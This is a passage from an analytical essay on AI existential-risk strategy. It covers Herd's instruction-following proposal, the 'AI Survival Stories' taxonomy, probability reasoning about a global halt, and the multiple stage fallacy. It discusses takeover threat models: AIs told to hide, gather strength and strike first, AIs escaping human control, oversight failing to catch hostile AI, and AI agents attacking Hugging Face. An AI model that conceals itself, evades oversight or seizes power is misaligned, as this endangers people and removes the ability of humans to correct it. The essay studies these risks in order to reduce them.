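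Seth Herd, a cognitive neuroscientist who now works on alignment, found most of these proposals unrealistic, given how governments make decisions. He believed there was a wider path that did not depend on broad coordination. Herd would shut down AGI development if he could, but he doesn't see how to get all of humanity to stop. So he looks for ways to align the kind of AGI that companies are likely to build first, which he expects to be agents based on language models that reason in English.

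Herd proposes making instruction-following the central goal of such an AI. Its developers would not have to define human values perfectly, and they could tell the AI to help find and correct its own faults as it became more capable. One critic doubts the idea is coherent, because people's wishes conflict and an AI would have to judge which to serve. Herd warns that the method would not help once an AI had escaped human control, and he puts humanity's chance of long-term survival at around 50%.

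In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd considers what happens if several people or governments have AIs that follow orders and can improve themselves. One owner could tell an AI to hide, build up its strength and attack before the others did. The first to attack would probably win, so each owner would have a reason not to wait. The danger grows with the number of owners, because it takes only one ruthless owner to attack.

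A commenter thought this was contradictory, because if the first attack is likely to win, the first responsible owner could use the same advantage to stop anyone else from building such an AI. Herd replied that the owner might not dare to, since the attempt could be bloody and might even start a nuclear war, and that decent people would hesitate longer than ruthless ones.

Herd thinks a handful of governments with such AIs might keep the peace for a while, as the nuclear powers have. His main hope is that the first people to control AGI will see the danger, declare a worldwide moratorium and use their AIs to enforce it, while sharing the benefits widely enough to win over other governments. His plan would still end in a global limit on AI, but fewer people would need to agree at the start. However, alignment would have to work first, and the first people to control AGI would have to be responsible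 and willing to act.

In August 2026, Herd argued that a future controlled by one or a few people might turn out better than most of his colleagues fear, because people tend to become kinder when they are safe and have everything they need. A critic replied that most people in that position would never think to ask their AI to make them wiser.

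## How likely is it that all the conditions are met?

A single unmet condition can make a plan fail, so a plan's chance of success depends on how likely all its conditions are to hold together. But humanity needs only one route to survival to work, so its overall chance of survival depends on how likely every route is to fail.

### Four survival stories

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from a two-step argument for doom. AI will become extremely powerful, and extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, one of these steps must be wrong, and they describe two main ways in which each could be:

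- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: some extremely powerful AI has the goal of destroying humanity, but people reliably detect and disable it.

They use "destroy" broadly to cover extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, and a world in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. A world that AI governs while leaving people free in their private lives counts as survival, though Aguirre would call it a defeat.

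The case against a technical plateau is that AI has progressed quickly and has a great deal of money and talent behind it. Disaster may not require superintelligence, since millions of AIs with human-level ability could be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and the armed forces. Sceptics reply that larger language models will never learn to plan, or that developers will run out of human writing to train them on. Cappelen and colleagues think such problems matter more for the next few decades than for the thousands of years their survival stories must cover.

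A ban faces three obstacles: people disagree about how dangerous AI is, companies and governments are tempted by its benefits, and nobody can end the AI race alone. The first obstacle has shrunk. Cappelen and colleagues quote Dario Amodei saying in April 2024 that "we don't have an emergency", but by September 2026 he was asking the whole industry to slow down.

They regard accidents as one of the most plausible routes to a ban. An accident would have to be large enough to frighten governments, clearly the fault of an AI, and hard to prevent with a small change to the system. Large accidents are less likely than small ones. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was clearly the work of AI agents, but a company can blame such an incident on one badly designed test.

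The historical precedents for an accident stopping a technology are weak. Cappelen and colleagues cite the *Hindenburg*, the airship that burned in 1937, and the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. But aeroplanes were about to replace passenger airships anyway, and the United States completed two new reactors in Georgia in 2023 and 2024.

A ban would have to last thousands of years to count as a cultural plateau. The main plans all propose only temporary restrictions, meant to make alignment or oversight more likely to succeed, so survival would still depend on one of the two succeeding after the restrictions end.

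In this taxonomy, alignment requires only that AI has no reason to destroy people. An AI that cared only about abstract mathematics, for example, might leave them alone. But AIs will probably have goals that bring them into conflict with people. One reason is the competition for resources and control that MIRI describes. Another is that companies want AI workers that will help them beat other companies. Even an AI that flew into space and never came back would not solve the problem, because its makers would build another one that they could use.

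The obstacle to oversight is that small risks add up. A 0.1% yearly chance of a fatal failure would come to about 2% over twenty years and 63% over a thousand. Keeping the total below 5% for a thousand years would require a yearly risk of about 0.005%. The total could stay small if the yearly risk kept falling, but Cappelen and colleagues expect AI systems to gain new abilities from time to time that existing safeguards can't handle. They also expect developers to treat success in making one system safe as a reason to build a more powerful one.

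### What is the chance that every story fails?

Doom requires all four stories to fail. Its probability is therefore

P(doom) = *f*₁ × *f*₂ × *f*₃ × *f*₄

where each *f* is the chance that a story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each is 50%, doom has a probability of 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each is 90%, the result is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

Cappelen and colleagues work through the probability estimates of several imaginary people. The table gives the chance that each story succeeds if the earlier ones have failed.

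| Imaginary person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

The philosophers claim only that the strong optimist is too confident and that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". They don't offer any of these rows as their own forecast. They argue that a low estimate of the risk requires a lot of confidence in some of the conditions. For example, to keep the total risk at or below 5%, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance of saving humanity must give alignment or oversight at least a 75% chance of doing so if the plateaus fail.

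Multiplying the probabilities also magnifies disagreement. The pessimist's probability that each story fails is nine times the strong optimist's, so the pessimist's probability of doom is 6,561 times as high.

The 5% figure is less secure than it looks because it depends on the number of stories. Adding a fifth story, also at 50%, would lower the moderate optimist's probability of doom to about 3%. As an earlier section showed, someone who gives 50% to each of the three claims behind the case for doom gets 12.5%. So a person who answers "50%" to every question can get 3%, 6% or 12.5%, depending on how someone else has divided the problem. The calculation is useful only if the person has a reason for each number.

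It does show how strong the necessity claim is. MIRI's leaders, who put extinction above 90% if governments don't intervene soon, have to believe that the other three stories almost always fail without a ban. The pessimist in the table, who gives each story a 10% chance, would still expect humanity to survive about 27% of the time without a ban. That person could think a ban is very important but couldn't consistently call it necessary.

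### What if a plan needs every condition?

Suppose a halt depends on six conditions. The United States and China must agree to it, the other countries in the chip supply chain must join, inspectors must find the chips, the agreement must last, researchers must solve alignment, and governments must wait until they do. If each condition has an independent 70% chance of being met, the chance that all six are met is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

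Independence is a poor assumption here because learning that one condition holds should change our estimate of how likely the others are. Governments frightened enough to sign a strict agreement would also be more willing to admit inspectors, put pressure on other countries and keep their promises.

Suppose instead that all six conditions depend on political will, which has a 40% chance of appearing. Each condition is 95% likely to hold if it appears, but none can hold without it. The chance that all six hold is then 0.4 × 0.95⁶, or about 29%. Each condition on its own has a 38% chance (0.4 × 0.95), so someone who overlooked the common cause and multiplied the six chances would get 0.38⁶, or about 0.3%, which is roughly a hundred times too low.

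Each condition's probability should assume that the earlier conditions have been met. The first condition has a 38% chance. If it is met, there must be political will, so each of the other five has a 95% chance. The chance that all six are met is then 0.38 × 0.95⁵, which is again about 29%.

Political will can get alignment research funded, but it can't guarantee that the research succeeds. If alignment had only a 50% chance of success even with strong political will, the plan's chance would fall from 29% to about 15%.

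Some conditions may also work against each other. thezvi agrees with critics that Plan A makes sense only if alignment is hard enough to require such a plan but easy enough to solve before the plan collapses. If there were a 30% chance that alignment is easy and a 30% chance that it is too hard, the plan could change the outcome in only the remaining 40% of cases. Similarly, the event that frightens governments into acting might come too late for them to prepare inspections.

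If each of six conditions has a 70% chance of being met, the chance that all six are met could be anywhere from zero to 70%. It would be 70% if the conditions always held or failed together, and zero if their failures were spread out so that at least one always failed. A plan can't be more likely to succeed than its least likely condition, so a critic who could show that China had only a 5% chance of agreeing to a necessary treaty would show that the plan had at most a 5% chance of success, without multiplying any probabilities.

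A common cause can make a plan that needs several conditions to hold more likely to succeed, but it can make the four survival stories less reliable as backups for one another. Suppose alignment and oversight each have a 50% chance of working. If they are independent, both fail 25% of the time. But if both depend on whether people can read an AI's intentions, they may fail together 50% of the time.

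### Do too many unlikely things have to go right?

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. In remarks that thezvi quotes, he says his first reaction to Plan A was that "too many low probability things have to go right for this to work out", which he took to mean that the plan was unrealistic. On reflection, he thought it showed that the problem was very hard and that Plan A was the best plan available. He now calls it a good plan and hopes for more work on it.

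His later doubts are consistent with his earlier view, because the best available plan can still be unlikely to work, just as the best treatment for a dangerous cancer may fail most patients.

thezvi makes a broader reply, that every possible future contains unlikely events, so a scenario without any would be even less likely. This is true of a scenario's details. A bridge player has about one chance in 635 billion of receiving any particular hand, yet every deal produces one. No sensible critic should reject Plan A because the citizen's dividend is unlikely to be exactly $25,000 in 2033.

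The reply is weaker when the plan needs an unlikely event. A card player who needs all four aces to win will lose more than 99% of the time, and it doesn't help that every other hand is improbable too. thezvi seems to accept this, since he adds that a good plan shouldn't rely on too many specific pieces of luck. It is therefore useful to ask, for each event in *AI 2040*, whether the plan would still work if something else happened. It could work with much slower economic growth, but probably not if China hid half its chips.

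Redwood's Greenblatt thinks Plan A is fairly robust, because he expects strong verification and transparency to achieve a lot even if governments carry out the rest badly. Some estimates from the plan's own proponents suggest something similar. The AI Futures Project gives the deal a roughly 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, while Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15%. If both figures are right and describe the same plan, most failures of the deal would not end in total catastrophe, so an intact deal would help but would not be strictly necessary.

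### The multiple stage fallacy

Yudkowsky has a name for the mistake of making something look impossible by dividing it into steps. He calls it the multiple stage fallacy. Kaufman, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), quotes his account of three errors:

1. People multiply the separate chances of the stages, when each chance should assume that the earlier stages have already happened.
2. They overlook other ways of reaching the same result, and so treat optional stages as necessary.
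3. They tend to choose middling probabilities, so a long enough list can make anything look nearly impossible.

Yudkowsky's main example is the statistician Nate Silver's list of six stages at which Donald Trump's campaign for the 2016 Republican nomination might fail. An even chance of passing each stage gives a 1.6% chance of winning the nomination. But a candidate who has won the early contests has shown that the original doubts about him were wrong, so his chance in the later ones should rise. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver kept his original beliefs when he imagined the later stages. He says people find it hard to revise their beliefs enough when they only imagine a success.

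The pandemic is another example. thezvi quotes a commenter who recalls how unlikely the large American unemployment payments of 2020 would have looked that January. thezvi admits that he didn't foresee them, but says they were a likely consequence of months of lockdowns. Someone who had multiplied a small chance of lockdowns by an equally small chance of payments would have badly underestimated the chance of both, because lockdowns made the payments likely.

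The six conditions above can illustrate the third error. If a critic splits each condition in two and gives every half a 70% chance, the plan's chance falls from 12% to 1.4%, although the plan hasn't changed. Each half would need a chance of about 84% to keep the result at 12%. Raising the six original estimates from 70% to 90% would raise the result to 53%, and few people can tell a 70% chance from a 90% chance when they have never seen anything like the event.

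Yudkowsky attacked Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of people for future revival, would work, and Kaufman thinks he goes too far. Kaufman replies that he did use conditional probabilities, and that he considered other routes to revival but found them too unlikely to matter much. He had also wanted cryonics to work, so he had no motive to invent obstacles. He concedes that it is hard to imagine the earlier steps vividly enough, and that his first version had so many categories of "other" problems that they alone gave a 75% chance of failure.

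He also defends the method in general. Businesses often estimate how many website visitors will buy something by estimating how many get through each step, and he says this works much better than guessing the total. Two examples of failure don't show that the method usually fails. But his business example is a favourable one, because a company can count how many people get through each step, while nobody has such a record for treaties on superintelligence.

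A critic of a halt can avoid the fallacy by listing only conditions that have no substitute, and by estimating how likely each one is assuming the earlier ones have been met. China's agreement probably belongs on that list. A particular inspection device might not, since spies or resident inspectors could do some of the same work.

The objection also applies to other plans. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* identifies eight conditions that Google's April 2025 safety plan depends on and says there are many more. For example, AI must improve without unexpectedly large jumps, tests must reveal dangerous abilities, and the company must devote enough of its computing power to alignment even when other uses would make more money. It argues that the plan fails if any of the eight is not met.

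The essay favours plans in which one measure can succeed when another fails. If three independent measures each have a 50% chance of working, there is a 12.5% chance that all three work and an 87.5% chance that at least one does. The essay also infers from Barnett and Scher's comparison of four courses that their halt depends on the fewest conditions. Having the fewest conditions would not by itself make the halt the most likely to succeed, as the essay admits in a footnote. A single condition with a 10% chance is less likely to be met than eight independent conditions with an 80% chance each, which have about a 17% chance of all being met.

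### Are there forecasts of an agreement?

The most specific forecasts in this debate come from members of the AI Futures Project, whose estimates of the chance that governments adopt Plan A range from 3% to 20%. If the plan carries a 15% risk of total catastrophe, the chance that governments adopt it and avoid catastrophe is between about 3% and 17%. These forecasters know the plan better than anyone, but they are assessing their own proposal.

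These figures are for something close to Plan A, so the chance of any agreement that limits advanced AI must be higher. The chance of a long halt could be higher or lower. Others give only rough judgements. Greenblatt says that Plan A "isn't likely to happen", while Soares thinks a complete shutdown "has a shot". thezvi expects finding terms acceptable to both the United States and China to be difficult at best, but points out that other agreements looked impossible until governments signed them.

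Forecasts could also affect the outcome. If two governments each fear superintelligence but will hold back only if the other does, a widely believed forecast that talks will fail gives both a reason to race. A low estimate may therefore partly reflect how pessimistic the governments are about each other, and it could change quickly if one of them conceded something it valued.

### Is a low chance a reason to give up?

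A small chance of success is no objection by itself. The case for trying depends on how much safer a successful plan would make people and on what happens if the attempt fails. Let *a* be the chance of survival if the plan succeeds, *b* the chance if nobody tries it, and *c* the chance if people try and fail. Trying improves the odds of survival if the plan's chance of success is greater than

(*b* − *c*) / (*a* − *c*)

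If a failed attempt does no damage, then *b* equals *c*, and any chance of success is enough as long as the plan would help. But a failed attempt might do damage if an agreement collapsed after countries had accumulated chips, or if the campaign for it took people away from safety research. The table shows three illustrations.

| Survival if nobody tries | Survival if the plan succeeds | Survival if the attempt fails | Chance of success needed |
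|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 9% | 2.4% |
| 60% | 85% | 58% | 7.4% |
| 90% | 94% | 89% | 20% |

A plan with a 10% chance of success is worth trying for the people in the first two rows and too risky for the person in the third. They could share the same politics and still disagree about the plan because they disagree about how dangerous the alternative is. The table covers only the danger to survival. Including other harms, such as delayed medicines and lost freedoms, would raise the threshold in all three rows.

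Someone deciding where to work should consider how much their effort would change the odds. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 7% with strong international cooperation (Plan A) and 75% with almost no effort to prevent one, according to an AI-generated abstract of his essay. On those figures, making the best case one percentage point more likely and the worst case one point less likely would lower the total risk by about 0.7 points. Yet the abstract says he would direct most effort to plans that need only a company or a small team inside one. That makes sense if a few more safety researchers can change what a company does but can hardly affect a summit between presidents. In July 2026, he still said it was worthwhile to push for something like Plan A.

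Work on one survival story can also hinder another. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that people who rely on a ban should concentrate on using accidents to win support for it, and may have reason to prefer liability after an accident over licences that prevent accidents. People who rely on oversight should want to prevent as many accidents as possible. ControlAI wants both a ban and licences, so by this reasoning its licences could make the ban harder to win. But that is a poor reason to let an accident happen, because the accident would certainly do harm and might not lead to a ban.

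A plan may also be worth preparing while its chances are still low. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready then will shape what follows. thezvi likewise thinks that more planning in January and February 2020 would have been extremely valuable, though most people would have dismissed it. This is a good argument for preparation that takes a long time and costs little. For example, a government that waited for a crisis to start work on the monitoring equipment for Plan A would have nothing to install when negotiations began.
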